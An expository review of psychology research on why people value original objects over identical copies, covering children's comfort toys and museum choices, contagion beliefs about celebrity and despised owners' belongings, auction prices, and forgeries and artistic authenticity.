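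Preschoolers chose the authentic object for a museum only when it had a famous association. By kindergarten, children also chose original creations, such as the first teddy bear over a brand-new one. By fourth grade, they also chose objects with personal associations. At every age, people distinguished between objects that belonged in a museum and objects they wanted, and children were willing to put undesirable things in a museum if they were authentic.

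A child can say that one object belongs in a museum but want another for herself, because museums keep things that matter to the public, while what she wants depends on what she could do with it at home. She can think that the first teddy bear belongs in a glass case and still want the new one to play with. By contrast, three-year-olds already want their own old attachment objects, but children don't say that objects with personal associations belong in a museum until about fourth grade.

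A preschooler who has been told that museums keep famous people's things could also answer correctly without caring about those things. Frazier and Gelman's results are good evidence that young children notice an object's history, but weaker evidence that they value it.

The Dutch researchers van Gerven, Land-Zandstra and Damsma (2018) investigated what lies behind such judgments in *Authenticity matters*, a study of 68 visitors aged 8 to 12 at a natural history museum. The children saw a real *Tyrannosaurus rex* toe bone, a real dinosaur footprint and two identical replicas of a toe bone. The researchers said that one replica belonged to Freek Vonk, a Dutch celebrity popular with children. The children rated how much each object belonged in a museum by sliding a ring along a life-size abacus. They then rated the objects again, imagining that only a marble-sized fragment of each was left.

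Van Gerven and colleagues used the fragments to separate contagion from association. If children value fossils as reminders of dinosaurs, breaking a fossil should destroy most of its value, because a shapeless lump of rock no longer reminds anyone of a dinosaur. If children think some quality of the dinosaur has passed into the rock, they should still value a fragment more than an intact replica. The researchers conclude that appearance and association both play a part, but that children value real fossils mainly because of contagion.

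The study's design doesn't fully support this conclusion. A marble-sized piece of a *Tyrannosaurus* bone is a piece of a *Tyrannosaurus*, and a child can value it for that reason without believing that the animal passed anything on to it. The test is evidence against the idea that fossils are only reminders, but it can't distinguish a belief in contagion from an interest in history.

### Keeping track of what is mine

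Children can also prefer an object simply because it belongs to them. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Gelman and Echelbarger cite a study by Harbaugh and colleagues that found that kindergartners show this effect no less strongly than adults do.

A child can favour her own toy over an identical one only if she keeps track of which is which. *The non-obvious basis of ownership* (Gelman, Manczak and Noles, 2012) tested this with the scrambled toys described earlier and found that three-year-olds could point out their own toy even when all the toys looked the same. *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children's Ownership Identification* (Hartley and Bird, 2022) notes that two-year-olds could not pick out their own toy from identical ones, and that two- and three-year-olds stopped preferring their own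 object when it was a dull wooden cube and the others were toy vehicles. Owning a toy gives it some added value for young children, but the appeal of a more exciting toy can easily outweigh this.

Three-year-olds look for evidence of an object's past. In another experiment that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, a researcher put two identical discs on a turntable, gave one to the child, and pretended to mark its underside with a pencil. The researcher then covered the discs and spun the turntable so the child lost track of them. When asked to find their own disc, children looked for the pencil mark, including when the researcher had not really made one.

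Young children also think that ownership limits what people may do with identical things. McEwan, Pesowski and Friedman tested 312 preschoolers in *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016). The children said that someone whose property had been taken could take it back from the culprit, but could not take an identical object that belonged to the culprit. The objects had no famous owner and the children had no attachment to them, so these judgments show that ownership alone can stop young children from treating identical objects as interchangeable.

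Ownership alone cannot explain why children in the copying-machine experiment preferred their original attachment objects. They could take home either the original or the copy, so they would have owned whichever they chose. Only the original had been theirs before, but that was also true of the ordinary toys, and most children gave those up.

### Autistic children

Research with autistic children suggests that a child can know that a toy is theirs without valuing it more for that reason. Hartley and Bird describe a 2018 experiment by Hartley and Fisher, who gave each child one of three toys at random and then offered to trade. The autistic and non-autistic children had similar vocabularies, at about the level of a child aged four years and ten months, and both groups were good at identifying who owned each toy. The non-autistic children rarely traded, but the autistic children often exchanged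 their toy for one they liked more. The non-autistic children also valued their own toy significantly more than an identical copy, while the autistic children did not.

In 2020, Hartley and colleagues found a similar difference with famous owners. Non-autistic children valued an object such as the cartoon character SpongeBob's spatula more highly than a similar object with an ordinary owner, but autistic children did not. Both groups responded in much the same way to newness and rarity, so the autistic children were sensitive to value in general.

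Hartley and Bird then tested 20 autistic children (average age 7.7) and 20 non-autistic children (average age 4.7). When the toys were identical, the autistic children could identify their own better than chance, but not the experimenter's. Trouble keeping track of other people's possessions might therefore explain some indifference to them, but not why the autistic children in the 2018 study gave up toys they knew were theirs.

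These experiments used famous characters' belongings and toys that the children had owned for a few minutes. They did not test whether an autistic child would accept a copy of a blanket she had slept with for years.

### Essence, history or attachment

Hood thinks children sense that an object they love, such as a blanket, has an essence that a machine can't copy, much as adults may feel about a celebrity's clothes. He told reporters that people would prefer the original even if a machine copied a favourite object "down to atomic level".

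If an object's essence is a physical trace of its owner, washing the object should weaken that essence. Diesendruck and Perez (2015), whose experiments Gelman and Echelbarger summarise, found that children were more willing to lend a favourite object to a bad character after someone had cleaned it thoroughly. This is the most direct support for the essence explanation among the studies of children's own possessions. But cleaning also removes the familiar smell, and that alone may make a child less protective of the object.

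Diesendruck and Perez also found that when feedback on a task raised children's self-worth, the children became more willing to part with a favourite object but no more willing to part with ordinary ones. This result is harder to explain by an essence, because the feedback changed nothing about the object, though it may have changed how much the children needed it.

A child who refuses a copy of her toy may value the original because of her attachment to it. Allan recounts the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's theory that a comfort object represents the mother when she is away. This explains why a child wants a comfort object, but not why she refuses an exact copy, which should represent the mother just as well. Her refusal makes more sense if she treats the toy as a companion. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood state their finding in their title, *Children attribute mental lives to toys only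 when they are emotionally attached*. A copy of a companion would not have shared the child's past, and *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* found that five- and six-year-olds thought a copied hamster would keep more of the original's physical properties than its memories.

The children may also have distrusted the copy. Hood and Bloom conclude that children's attachments to individual objects do not depend on any properties the children can perceive. That follows from the first study only if the children believed the copy was perfect. They had seen the machine copy a green block, which is much simpler than an old blanket, and they never got to compare their own object with a copy. A child might accept a slight risk of a bad copy with a toy she merely likes, but not with the one she needs to fall asleep.

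The University of Bristol describes a girl called Laurel who lost her toy, Mouse, and received a knitted copy made from a photograph. She was delighted with the copy but noticed the difference and never became as attached to it. The experience may have taught her to be careful.

The evidence that children value an object's history is strongest for the Queen's goblet, because they accepted a copy of the silver object as equal to the original. For attachment objects, the child's relationship with the toy explains more of the preference than ownership does, and doubts about the copy may add to it. None of these results requires a belief in a hidden essence, although several are compatible with one.

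Parents who secretly alternate a beloved toy with an identical spare have already set up a better test, because both toys end up with the same smell and the same amount of time in the child's bed. If the child learned about the swap and still insisted on the toy she had first, neither physical contact nor a difference in feel could easily explain her choice.

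## Why does washing a celebrity's sweater change its price?

A stranger's sweater is a better test of whether touch adds value than a child's blanket, which the child also owns, remembers and knows by smell. Newman and Bloom (2014), in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, found that sterilising a sweater lowered people's bids if it had belonged to an admired celebrity but raised them if it had belonged to a despised person. They attribute both changes to contagion, the supposed transfer of personal qualities by touch.

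### The law of contagion

The idea comes from anthropology. In *The Golden Bough* (1890), James Frazer proposed two principles of magic. The first was that like produces like. The second, quoted in *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic*, was that things that have once been in contact "continue to act on each other at a distance". Anthropologists of the time thought that only traditional societies held such beliefs. The Hua of New Guinea, for example, believe that contact transfers a good or bad life essence called *nu*, which strongly affects whoever receives it.

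Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, showed that Americans react in similar ways. People did not want a drink that a dead, sterilised cockroach had briefly touched. They liked a laundered shirt less if someone they disliked had worn it than if someone they liked or felt neutral about had. Other tasks tested Frazer's principle of similarity. For instance, people rejected fudge shaped like dog faeces and threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked. All 50 participants showed some of these effects.

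Most participants knew that their reactions made no sense. Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Head versus heart*, recall that people in face-to-face studies often laughed at themselves or almost apologised. In one experiment, participants watched someone pour sugar from a shop packet into two clean bottles, and then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label as cyanide. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water from the bottle with the cyanide label. "Contagion" in this research therefore often refers to a feeling that people have but don't endorse, and it is a separate question whether a preference based on such a feeling is a mistake.

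### Washing the sweater or reknitting it

In 1994, Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin asked what people imagine contact transfers. Fedotova and Rozin (2018) explain the reasoning in *Contamination, association, or social communication*. Suppose a woman refuses to wear a sweater that belonged to a man she hates. If the sweater merely reminds her of him, washing it shouldn't help, but reknitting it into a scarf should, because the scarf looks different. If she feels that the wool has absorbed something from him, washing might remove it but reknitting would not.

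When the source was hepatitis or faeces, most people answered as if the transferred quality were a physical substance that cleaning could remove. When it was an evil person or a lover, cleaning generally made little difference, as though the quality were spiritual, although it did reduce the effect for some people. The same person could think in both ways. So if washing a sweater changes how people feel about it, that is evidence for contagion, but a lack of change doesn't rule contagion out, because they may think the quality won't wash out.

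Fedotova and Rozin tested the reminder explanation more directly. They asked 131 American adults to compare an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used with a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf*. *Mein Kampf* was the stronger reminder of Hitler for 69 per cent of them, and the dictionary for 21 per cent. If people avoid whatever reminds them of Hitler, most should have preferred to hold the dictionary, but 43 per cent did, and 47 per cent preferred *Mein Kampf*. Of the 62 people who preferred to hold *Mein Kampf*, 39 had called it the stronger reminder.

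The even split suggests that reminders matter too, since contagion alone would have made nearly everyone avoid the dictionary. In another comparison, 60 per cent preferred a new blanket that looked like al-Qaeda's flag, and 21 per cent preferred a laundered blanket that members of an al-Qaeda cell had used. Contagion seems to have had a much stronger effect than reminders here, but some people would avoid any blanket a stranger had used.

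### Touch, reminders and resale value

Celebrities' possessions can fetch prices that have little to do with their usefulness. One buyer paid $48,875 for Jackie Kennedy's tape measure, and another paid $3,300 for a footstool that had belonged to the fraudster Bernie Madoff (ScienceBlog, *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein?*). *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) compares three explanations for such purchases. The object might remind the buyer of its owner, the buyer might expect that other people would want to buy it, or the buyer might feel that it still contains some remnant of the owner.

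Some buyers clearly want celebrity items because other people want them. According to Science News' *Bieber fever and other contagions reveal some things about fame*, the top bidder for a lock of Justin Bieber's hair was an online casino, which had previously bought William Shatner's kidney stone. The casino presumably expected people to pay to see these items, but that doesn't explain why people would want to see them.

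*Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, describes the original experiments, which Newman and colleagues ran. In the first, 245 adults each named either a living celebrity or someone they knew personally. Depending on the group, the person had to be incredibly moral, incredibly immoral or a mixture. Participants then imagined owning that person's sweater, wristwatch or gloves, and rated how much they wanted the object. To measure contagion, Newman and colleagues asked how much participants would like to hug the person or shake their hand, and how much they would like to hold the object. To measure market demand, the researchers asked whether other people would pay for the object or be impressed by it.

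Both fame and good character made the objects more desirable. Chan and colleagues calculated that the person's moral character accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in how much participants wanted the object, and fame for about 5 per cent. Moral character had a large effect on the desire for contact (39 per cent), while fame had a very large effect on perceived demand (61 per cent). The pattern for wanting the object was therefore closer to the pattern for contact than to the pattern for demand.

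This is weak evidence for contagion, because the questions overlap. Someone who wants to own a sweater will usually want to hold it, and people like to hug those they admire whether or not they think anything is passed on by touch. Chan and colleagues thought "contagion" was a poor name for these answers and relabelled them "desire for physical contact".

The second experiment is more informative because Newman and colleagues varied how much contact the owner had had with the sweater. They asked 455 adults to name either a favourite living celebrity or a living person they considered evil. Participants imagined finding that person's sweater on eBay and said how willing they would be to buy it, compared with an identical used sweater that the person had never owned. They answered again after reading more about the sweater. Some read that it was one of the owner's favourites and that the owner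 had worn it often, while others read that the owner had never opened the box. Another group read that demand for the owner's things was high, and a fourth read that it was low.

People were more willing to buy an admired celebrity's sweater if the celebrity had worn it often, and less willing if the celebrity had never opened the box. The pattern reversed for a despised owner. News of high demand, however, made people more willing to buy the sweater whether they admired or despised the owner. Resale value evidently matters, but it can't explain why wearing has opposite effects for the two kinds of owner.

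A fan could still prefer the well-worn sweater without feeling that anything of the celebrity had passed into it. A favourite sweater was part of the celebrity's life and reflects something of their taste, whereas an unopened gift was hardly theirs. To separate the effect of touch from the effect of this history, an experiment has to change what remains of the touch while keeping the history the same.

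### The sterilised sweater

In a 2014 experiment, Newman and Bloom asked 435 volunteers how much they would bid for a sweater that had belonged to a famous person, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*. Some volunteers imagined an owner they admired and others an owner they despised. Some also read that professionals had sterilised the sweater, that it had been moved to the auction house, where other people would have handled it, or that the buyer could never resell it.

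Sterilising an admired owner's sweater lowered bids by 14.5 per cent, and banning its resale lowered them by 8.9 per cent. Handling by movers made hardly any difference. For a despised owner's sweater, sterilising raised bids by 17.2 per cent and handling by movers raised them by 9.4 per cent, while a resale ban lowered them by about as much as it did for an admired owner's.

Contagion explains both price changes, since cleaning would remove something desirable from the admired celebrity's sweater and something unpleasant from the disliked celebrity's. A preference for clean clothes alone can't explain them, because sterilising should then have raised the price of both sweaters. The reminder explanation doesn't easily account for them either, because a sterilised sweater looks the same and should bring its owner to mind just as well.

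But the experiment can't show that buyers are thinking of an invisible essence. A worn sweater may contain the owner's hair, sweat and skin cells, which sterilising destroys or at least alters. A fan might want those traces, much as a collector might want a lock of hair. Some buyers may also want the sweater exactly as the celebrity left it, so any later treatment would spoil it. Neither reason requires magical thinking, although the second explains only the lower bids for an admired owner's sweater. It is also odd that handling by movers weakened a hated person's influence but not an admired one's. If contact has a permanent effect, as Frazer's law holds, handling by strangers shouldn't have weakened either.

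### Kennedy, Monroe and Madoff

Earlier evidence for contagion had come mostly from laboratories (Yale Daily News, *Contagion beliefs powerful*, 2014), so Newman and Bloom also looked at what buyers had paid in real auctions. They collected the prices of 1,297 items connected with John F. Kennedy, 288 with Marilyn Monroe and 489 with Bernie Madoff, including furniture, jewellery, books and tableware. Auction houses rarely know whether an owner touched an item, so three people who did not know the hypothesis rated how much contact the owner had probably had with it, on a scale from one to eight. A fork would score high and a wall decoration low.

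Newman and Bloom compared these ratings with the gap between each item's sale price and the auction house's estimate. Using the estimate accounts for the fact that jewellery costs more than tableware, whoever owned it. Kennedy's and Monroe's items tended to sell further above their estimates when they had higher contact ratings. Madoff's items with higher ratings tended to sell for slightly less relative to their estimates.

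This evidence is valuable because buyers were spending their own money, but contact wasn't the only difference between a fork and a wall decoration. Things people touch often, such as clothes and cutlery, are also more personal, and a buyer might find them more interesting as history. Also, a specialist who expected fans to pay extra for intimate objects would have raised the estimate accordingly, so the study measures only the part of the premium that the auction houses failed to predict.

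The auction result is also in some tension with earlier research on contagion. Fedotova and Rozin describe insensitivity to dose as one of contagion's defining features, meaning a brief touch has nearly as much effect as a long one. On that view, a dress that Monroe wore once should be about as desirable as one she wore every week. The auction result could still fit if the ratings mainly reflected the chance that the owner had touched an item at all. Kennedy, for example, must have touched his fork but may never have touched the picture on the wall.

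Contact made no difference to the price of items that sold for more than $10,000. Smithsonian magazine suggests that people set magical thinking aside when an item is expensive enough to be a serious investment. A 2007 study by Rozin and colleagues offers some support, because participants showed less magical thinking when the question was about money. The researchers asked about wearing a laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for one day. Among Philadelphia jurors who rated how pleasant this would be, 17 per cent showed no aversion. Among other jurors, who said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, 66 per cent would pay nothing. The figures for students were 18 and 52 per cent.

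However, contact ratings may have failed to predict prices above $10,000 because most of those items were jewellery, which people generally wear against the skin. If nearly all the expensive lots had similar ratings, the ratings could hardly predict their prices. Sorting items by sale price also creates a problem, because a high price may already include a premium for contact. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence that wealthy buyers are less superstitious.

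### Hated and admired owners

Contagion seems to explain aversion better than attraction. In Fedotova and Rozin's last experiment, 156 students imagined handling a freshly laundered T-shirt worn for three years by Martin Luther King, Adolf Hitler, a heroic firefighter or a convicted child molester. They rated, from −100 to +100, how pleasant it would be to handle each shirt with bare hands and with latex gloves.

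Students who imagined holding the shirts preferred wearing gloves by about 10 points for Hitler's and 12 points for the child molester's. Gloves don't make a shirt any less of a reminder of its owner, so this result favours contagion. Other students imagined ripping the shirts up. Fedotova and Rozin reasoned that people who wear gloves only to show disapproval would need them less when ripping up a shirt, since ripping it already shows disapproval. But the preference for gloves did not shrink, and for the child molester's shirt it rose to 26 points, perhaps because ripping a shirt involves more contact.

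The students had no significant preference for or against touching King's or the firefighter's shirt with bare hands. If people wanted to absorb something from a person they admire, they should have preferred bare hands. Fedotova and Rozin acknowledge that the wish to touch an admired person's things may have little to do with acquiring an essence. The shirts had been laundered, so perhaps the students thought the good qualities had washed out, but it is unclear why they would not have thought the same of Hitler's bad ones. The lower bids for a sterilised celebrity sweater remain the better evidence for positive contagion.

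Contagion alone also can't explain the market in hated people's possessions. It predicts that Madoff's footstool would be worth less than an ordinary one. As Chan and colleagues note, the belongings of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, sold for about $190,000. Curiosity, historical interest and the expectation of resale must outweigh any aversion buyers feel.

### Serial numbers and factories

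Some researchers have extended contagion to objects that the admired person never touched. Chan and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Smith, Newman and Dhar found that people prefer products with low serial numbers because they seem closer in time to the maker. One of their examples was the Beatles' *White Album*. The original pressing had about three million copies, so none was very rare, but those with lower numbers sold for more. The preference remained when the researchers held physical contact constant. In *Authenticity is contagious* (2014), Newman and Dhar applied the same idea to goods from a brand's original place of manufacture.

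Smith and colleagues call the preference for low numbers "temporal contagion". But if contagion doesn't require contact, it is hard to distinguish from an interest in history. A collector who wants record number 12 may think that some of the Beatles' essence reached the early copies and then ran out, or he may just like owning one of the first. Washing the record wouldn't help us tell which, because there is nothing on it to wash off. Stavrova and colleagues' claim that a composer's intentions can contaminate a piece of music raises the same problem, since music can't be touched.

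### The registered replication

Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 experiments when they planned their own. They chose a registered report, in which reviewers assess the methods before the researchers collect any data. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which runs such reviews, accepted the plan in principle in May 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*). The organisation's page still showed only the plan in November 2025, and no results appear to be public yet. The numbers in the manuscript's results section are random placeholders.

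Chan and colleagues plan to recruit 1,200 Americans online. They multiplied the largest original sample, 455, by two and a half and rounded up, so that they could detect effects much smaller than the original ones. Each participant will complete versions of the first and second experiments. They will count the replication as successful if both experiments produce effects in the original direction, mixed if only one does, and failed if neither does.

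Chan and colleagues also added a question about how much participants would like to meet the person by video call. If the answers follow the same pattern as those about hugs and handshakes, the original measure may have captured liking for the person more than a wish for physical contact. One reviewer, in *Referee Report* (2025), asked them to acknowledge that what people personally value and what they think the market wants may influence each other. Another recommended against the replication, arguing that celebrity contagion was not an established enough theory to deserve one.

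Chan and colleagues left the third experiment from 2011 out of their plan because its effects were much weaker and attempts to replicate social priming have had a very poor record. In that experiment, Newman and colleagues primed people by exposing them to the concept of contagion too briefly for them to notice, and reported a change in their willingness to buy celebrities' things. The argument for contagion doesn't depend heavily on this result. But the plan also doesn't cover the sterilised sweater or the auctions, so even a clear success would leave the most distinctive evidence without an independent check.

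### The United States and India

Almost all of these participants lived in the United States. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, compared Americans with Indians. They told 241 adults that physicists had built a machine that could duplicate any object exactly, an imaginary version of the copying machine that Hood and Bloom had shown to children. Each person considered one object: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants estimated the prices of the original and the copy, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. Gjersoe and colleagues averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

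| Object | US: original | US: copy | US: gap | India: original | India: copy | India: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 37 | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 50 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 40 | 73 | 45 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 31 | 76 | 44 | 32 |

Americans valued every original well above its copy. Indians also valued the original bone and moon rock well above their copies, but their gap was far smaller for the painting and not statistically significant for the sweater. The gap for the bone was 12 points smaller in India than in the United States. Neither that difference between the countries nor the one for the moon rock was statistically significant, but with only about 30 people from each country per object, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

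Because Indian participants might have cared less about an American president, Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the study with 609 people, who imagined a sweater belonging to their own favourite living celebrity and estimated only prices. This time Indians also priced the original sweater significantly above its copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans for both the sweater and the painting. The countries again did not differ significantly on the bone or the moon rock, which makes it unlikely that Indian participants had misunderstood the machine or cared less about authenticity in general.

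Gjersoe and colleagues argue from earlier studies that people in India are more sensitive to contagion, whereas they should be less sensitive if contagion were the whole explanation. Hejmadi and colleagues found that four- and five-year-old Hindu children in India were more sensitive to physical and spiritual contagion than American children, and thought contamination was harder to remove. Meyer and colleagues asked adults about transplants from morally good and bad donors. The Americans worried mainly about internal organs such as hearts, while the Indians also worried about skin grafts and even pacemakers.

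Gjersoe and colleagues propose that Americans value these objects more because people in individualistic cultures place more value on unique persons, and therefore on the things those persons made or owned. This would explain why the countries differed on the sweater and the painting but not on the moon rock. But they did not measure how individualistic each participant was, and two countries can differ in many other ways. The argument against contagion is also incomplete, because much of the Indian evidence concerns contamination, and people who strongly fear a bad person's touch need not be strongly attracted to a good person's.

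Even among Americans, contagion does not easily explain the results for the dinosaur bone and the moon rock. Neither object had a famous owner, but Americans marked down the copied bone by 40 points, about as much as the copied painting. An admired person's touch may add to a sweater's value, but people prefer some originals to exact copies even when no such person has touched them.

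## Why does a painting lose value when it proves to be a forgery?

A painting can lose most of its value when people find out who really painted it. In 1937, *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer, and art lovers held it in high esteem. Jarrett recounts in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012) that its value quickly collapsed when people learned that the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren had painted it, even though the paint and canvas had not changed.

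Van Meegeren invented the composition of *Emmaus* and imitated Vermeer's style, so there was no original to compare it with. The painting was therefore not a perfect duplicate, but it raises the similar question of how a painting can lose value without changing.

A painting can lose value by selling for less, giving viewers less pleasure, or earning its painter less credit. One of these losses can occur without the others. For example, a collector might still enjoy looking at a forgery that he could never sell. Most experiments on art measure only one of the three.

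### What philosophers think is wrong with a forgery

Philosophers have argued about perfect replicas since the mid-1960s. Giombini (2019), in *Perceiving Authenticity*, divides these philosophers into originalists, who think that people can't appreciate an artwork without correctly identifying it, and anti-originalists, who see no aesthetic reason to favour an original.

Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* was exactly as beautiful after the exposure as before, but that it lacked originality. Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and Van Meegeren merely reused it in the twentieth. This explains why *Emmaus* is not a great achievement, but an honest modern follower of Vermeer would be just as unoriginal. Unlike that follower, a forger has also lied about who made the picture.

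In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman doubted that a forgery looks the same to someone who knows it is one. A viewer who can't yet tell an original from a forgery, but knows that they differ, has a reason to look for the difference and may learn to see it with practice. Her knowledge affects how she looks at the two pictures now. Goodman noted that once experts had separated the Van Meegerens from the Vermeers, even laypeople could tell them apart. But his argument requires a difference that someone could eventually find, so it gives a viewer no reason to prefer an original to a perfect duplicate unless she doubts that the duplicate is perfect.

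Denis Dutton argued that a painting, like a concert, is a performance, and that people judge it by what the artist achieved. In one of his examples, a listener is impressed by the speed of a piano recording until he learns that an engineer sped it up. The recording sounds the same as before, but the pianist did not play that fast. Similarly, Van Meegeren was skilful, but he had not achieved what Vermeer had. Lessing treats originality as separate from a picture's beauty, whereas Dutton sees judging the achievement as part of appreciating the work.

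Gregory Currie holds that a copy differs aesthetically from an original only if people can perceive a difference, which seems to contradict Dutton's view. But *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020) also cites Currie for the idea that one work can be artistically better than another because it is a greater achievement. Both claims can be true if aesthetic value depends on what people can see and artistic value also depends on achievement. A perfect copy of a Vermeer would then look as good as the original without being as great an achievement. Much of the dispute is therefore about what should count as "aesthetic".

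A forgery can also affect how people see other paintings. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that philosophers have focused too narrowly on the forged work, and that an undetected forgery may do much more harm than they have recognised because people rely on experts to develop their understanding of art. For example, someone who learned from *Emmaus* what a Vermeer looks like would judge genuine Vermeers by the wrong standard.

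### Copy or coincidence

If Dutton is right that people judge paintings as performances, ordinary viewers should value the same picture less when they think its painter copied someone else. Newman and Bloom tested this in *Art and authenticity* (2012). They showed 180 people two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge, both actually by Jim Rilko. Half the participants read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and the rest read that one artist had copied the other's painting. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed.

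People who believed in the coincidence gave the two paintings similar values. According to Jarrett, people who believed that one was a copy gave the copy an especially low value and the other painting an especially high one. The copying story seems to have both raised the original's value and lowered the copy's.

Contagion can't easily explain this result, because each artist had touched his own canvas in both stories, and scarcity can't explain it either, because each painting was the only one of its kind. The copyist had done much the same physical work as an artist who painted the bridge independently, but he hadn't decided how to turn the scene into a picture, which is what should matter under Dutton's theory.

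However, participants may have assumed that a painter who copies other people's work is less talented, or they may have disapproved of copying. They were also estimating how much money the paintings were worth, so they could have been reporting what they knew about the art market. Americans also valued a famous artist's painting above an exact copy from the imaginary machine that Gjersoe and colleagues described. Disapproval of copying should not apply to a machine, so it can't be the whole explanation for people's preference for originals. But Dutton's theory can also explain this result, because a machine's copy involves no artistic performance.

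### The artist's hand

Newman and Bloom also tested whether the artist's touch adds value. In an experiment Newman describes in *The duality of art*, people valued an authorised reproduction of an artwork much less if the artist's assistant had made it than if the artist had. The same change made no such difference to comparable objects that weren't art.

This result is harder for the performance theory to explain, because neither the artist nor the assistant was inventing anything new. It makes more sense if people care about the artist's personal involvement. Participants may also have expected the artist to make a better reproduction, or known that collectors pay more for the artist's own. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of this experiment.

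In another experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker had worked mostly by hand, and others that he had relied on machinery. Newman says the total effort was the same in both versions. People valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked mostly by hand, but handwork made far less difference to the value of the furniture.

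Newman and Bloom attribute the effect of handwork to contagion. But a sculptor who works by hand also controls more of the details, so people may have credited him with more of the finished object. The sterilised sweater was a better test because cleaning it changed what remained of the owner's touch but not what the owner had done. The effect of handwork on the bronze was also much larger when there was only one original than when there were 100. Contagion doesn't obviously predict this, since a sculptor could have handled all 100.

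Newman combines the two explanations by proposing that people see an artwork as an extension of the artist's mind and body. The covered bridges result would then show that the artist's mind matters, and the bronze result that his body does. The proposal fits both results, but it would also have fitted if only one of the two effects had appeared, so it needs to include a prediction of when each should matter more.

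Liao and colleagues pointed out that these experiments measured only monetary value, and studied judgments of artistic quality instead. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of six tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer and sent the files to Belgium, where computer-controlled looms wove eight copies of each. Visitors rated the quality of each tapestry and said how much they agreed with statements about it, for example that it contained Perry's "true essence".

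Visitors who agreed more strongly with the statements about essence also gave the tapestries higher ratings. Each extra point on the seven-point essence scale was associated with a quality rating about a quarter of a point higher. Believing that the tapestries were rare made no significant difference, although it did in an online version of the study with 199 Americans.

Liao and colleagues describe this as an effect of contagion, but the study can't show that one belief caused the other. Someone who already admires a tapestry may be more willing to say that it embodies its artist. To influence visitors' beliefs, the researchers told half of them about the looms at the start and the other half at the end, but the two groups' essence ratings, 4.90 and 5.19, did not differ significantly. Visitors who had just read that machines wove the tapestries still tended to agree that the tapestries contained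 Perry's essence. They may have taken "essence" to mean Perry's ideas or style, neither of which requires the artist's touch.

### Is a copy of "Dawn" still "Dawn"?

People might refuse to count a copy as the same artwork, whatever they think it is worth. Newman, Bartels and Smith examined this in *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014). In their first study, 37 undergraduates read about Tamble, an object a college student made by pouring liquid plastic into a mould. Half read that it was a sculpture, and half that it was a tool. In the story, either the student or somebody else then made an exact duplicate, and the original was permanently lost.

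According to Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, participants were less likely to accept a duplicate of an object called Tamble as a continuation of the original when they thought Tamble was a sculpture. They accepted a duplicate sculpture more readily if the student had made it himself. Since the object and the manufacturing process were the same, calling the object art seems to have changed people's answers, but the sample was very small.

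The second study was larger and compared several explanations. It presented 303 adults with stories about a painting called "Dawn", which varied in three respects:

- The artist had either spent several weeks painting it himself or told an assistant how to paint it.
- He had either thought hard about the design or used another artist's design.
- He either considered it one of his finest achievements or had made it for a hotel lobby and thought of it as selling out.

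Everyone then read that mould had damaged the painting, so the gallery hired another artist to duplicate it and destroyed the original. They rated how far they agreed that the duplicate was still "Dawn". Only the first detail had a strong effect. People were more likely to say that the duplicate was not the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* reports the opposite result, but Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* quotes the researchers, who clearly describe the effect as given here.

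Some participants explained their answers in terms of touch or a soul. One wrote, "It is a copy, it has no soul." Another accepted the duplicate because the artist hadn't painted the original either, so nothing of him was missing. Newman and his colleagues found it odd that the people who talked about an immaterial soul were the ones who insisted on the same physical canvas. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz has similarly suggested that if the *Mona Lisa* burned, people might rather see the ashes than a copy.

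These remarks are better evidence for a belief in contagion than prices are, because participants offered them in their own words. But only some participants gave such explanations, and "soul" may be a figure of speech for the artist's effort and feeling. Their answers also don't show how much they would have enjoyed the duplicate, since a person can say that it isn't "Dawn" and still think it just as beautiful.

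Another surprise is that the source of the design had so little effect, since copying another artist's picture greatly reduced a painting's value in the covered-bridge experiment. Participants in the two experiments answered different questions, which may explain the difference. Whether the artist invented the design may affect how much credit he deserves without affecting whether a later canvas is the same painting.

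Contagion also doesn't explain why people treat paintings differently from books. Dickens touched his manuscripts just as Leonardo touched the *Mona Lisa*, and people may well value a manuscript for that reason. Yet in Marsh and Hick's *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art* (2014), nearly all of 32 participants said a novel, play, poem or piece of music would still exist if someone destroyed its original, while far fewer said this of a painting or sculpture.

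Even for visual art, few people think a work exists only in its original. Marsh and Hick asked another 62 people to imagine being a villain who wanted to prevent anyone from ever experiencing a work again. Only about 10 per cent thought destroying the original painting would be enough. More than half said the villain would also have to destroy all the copies, photographs and memories of it.

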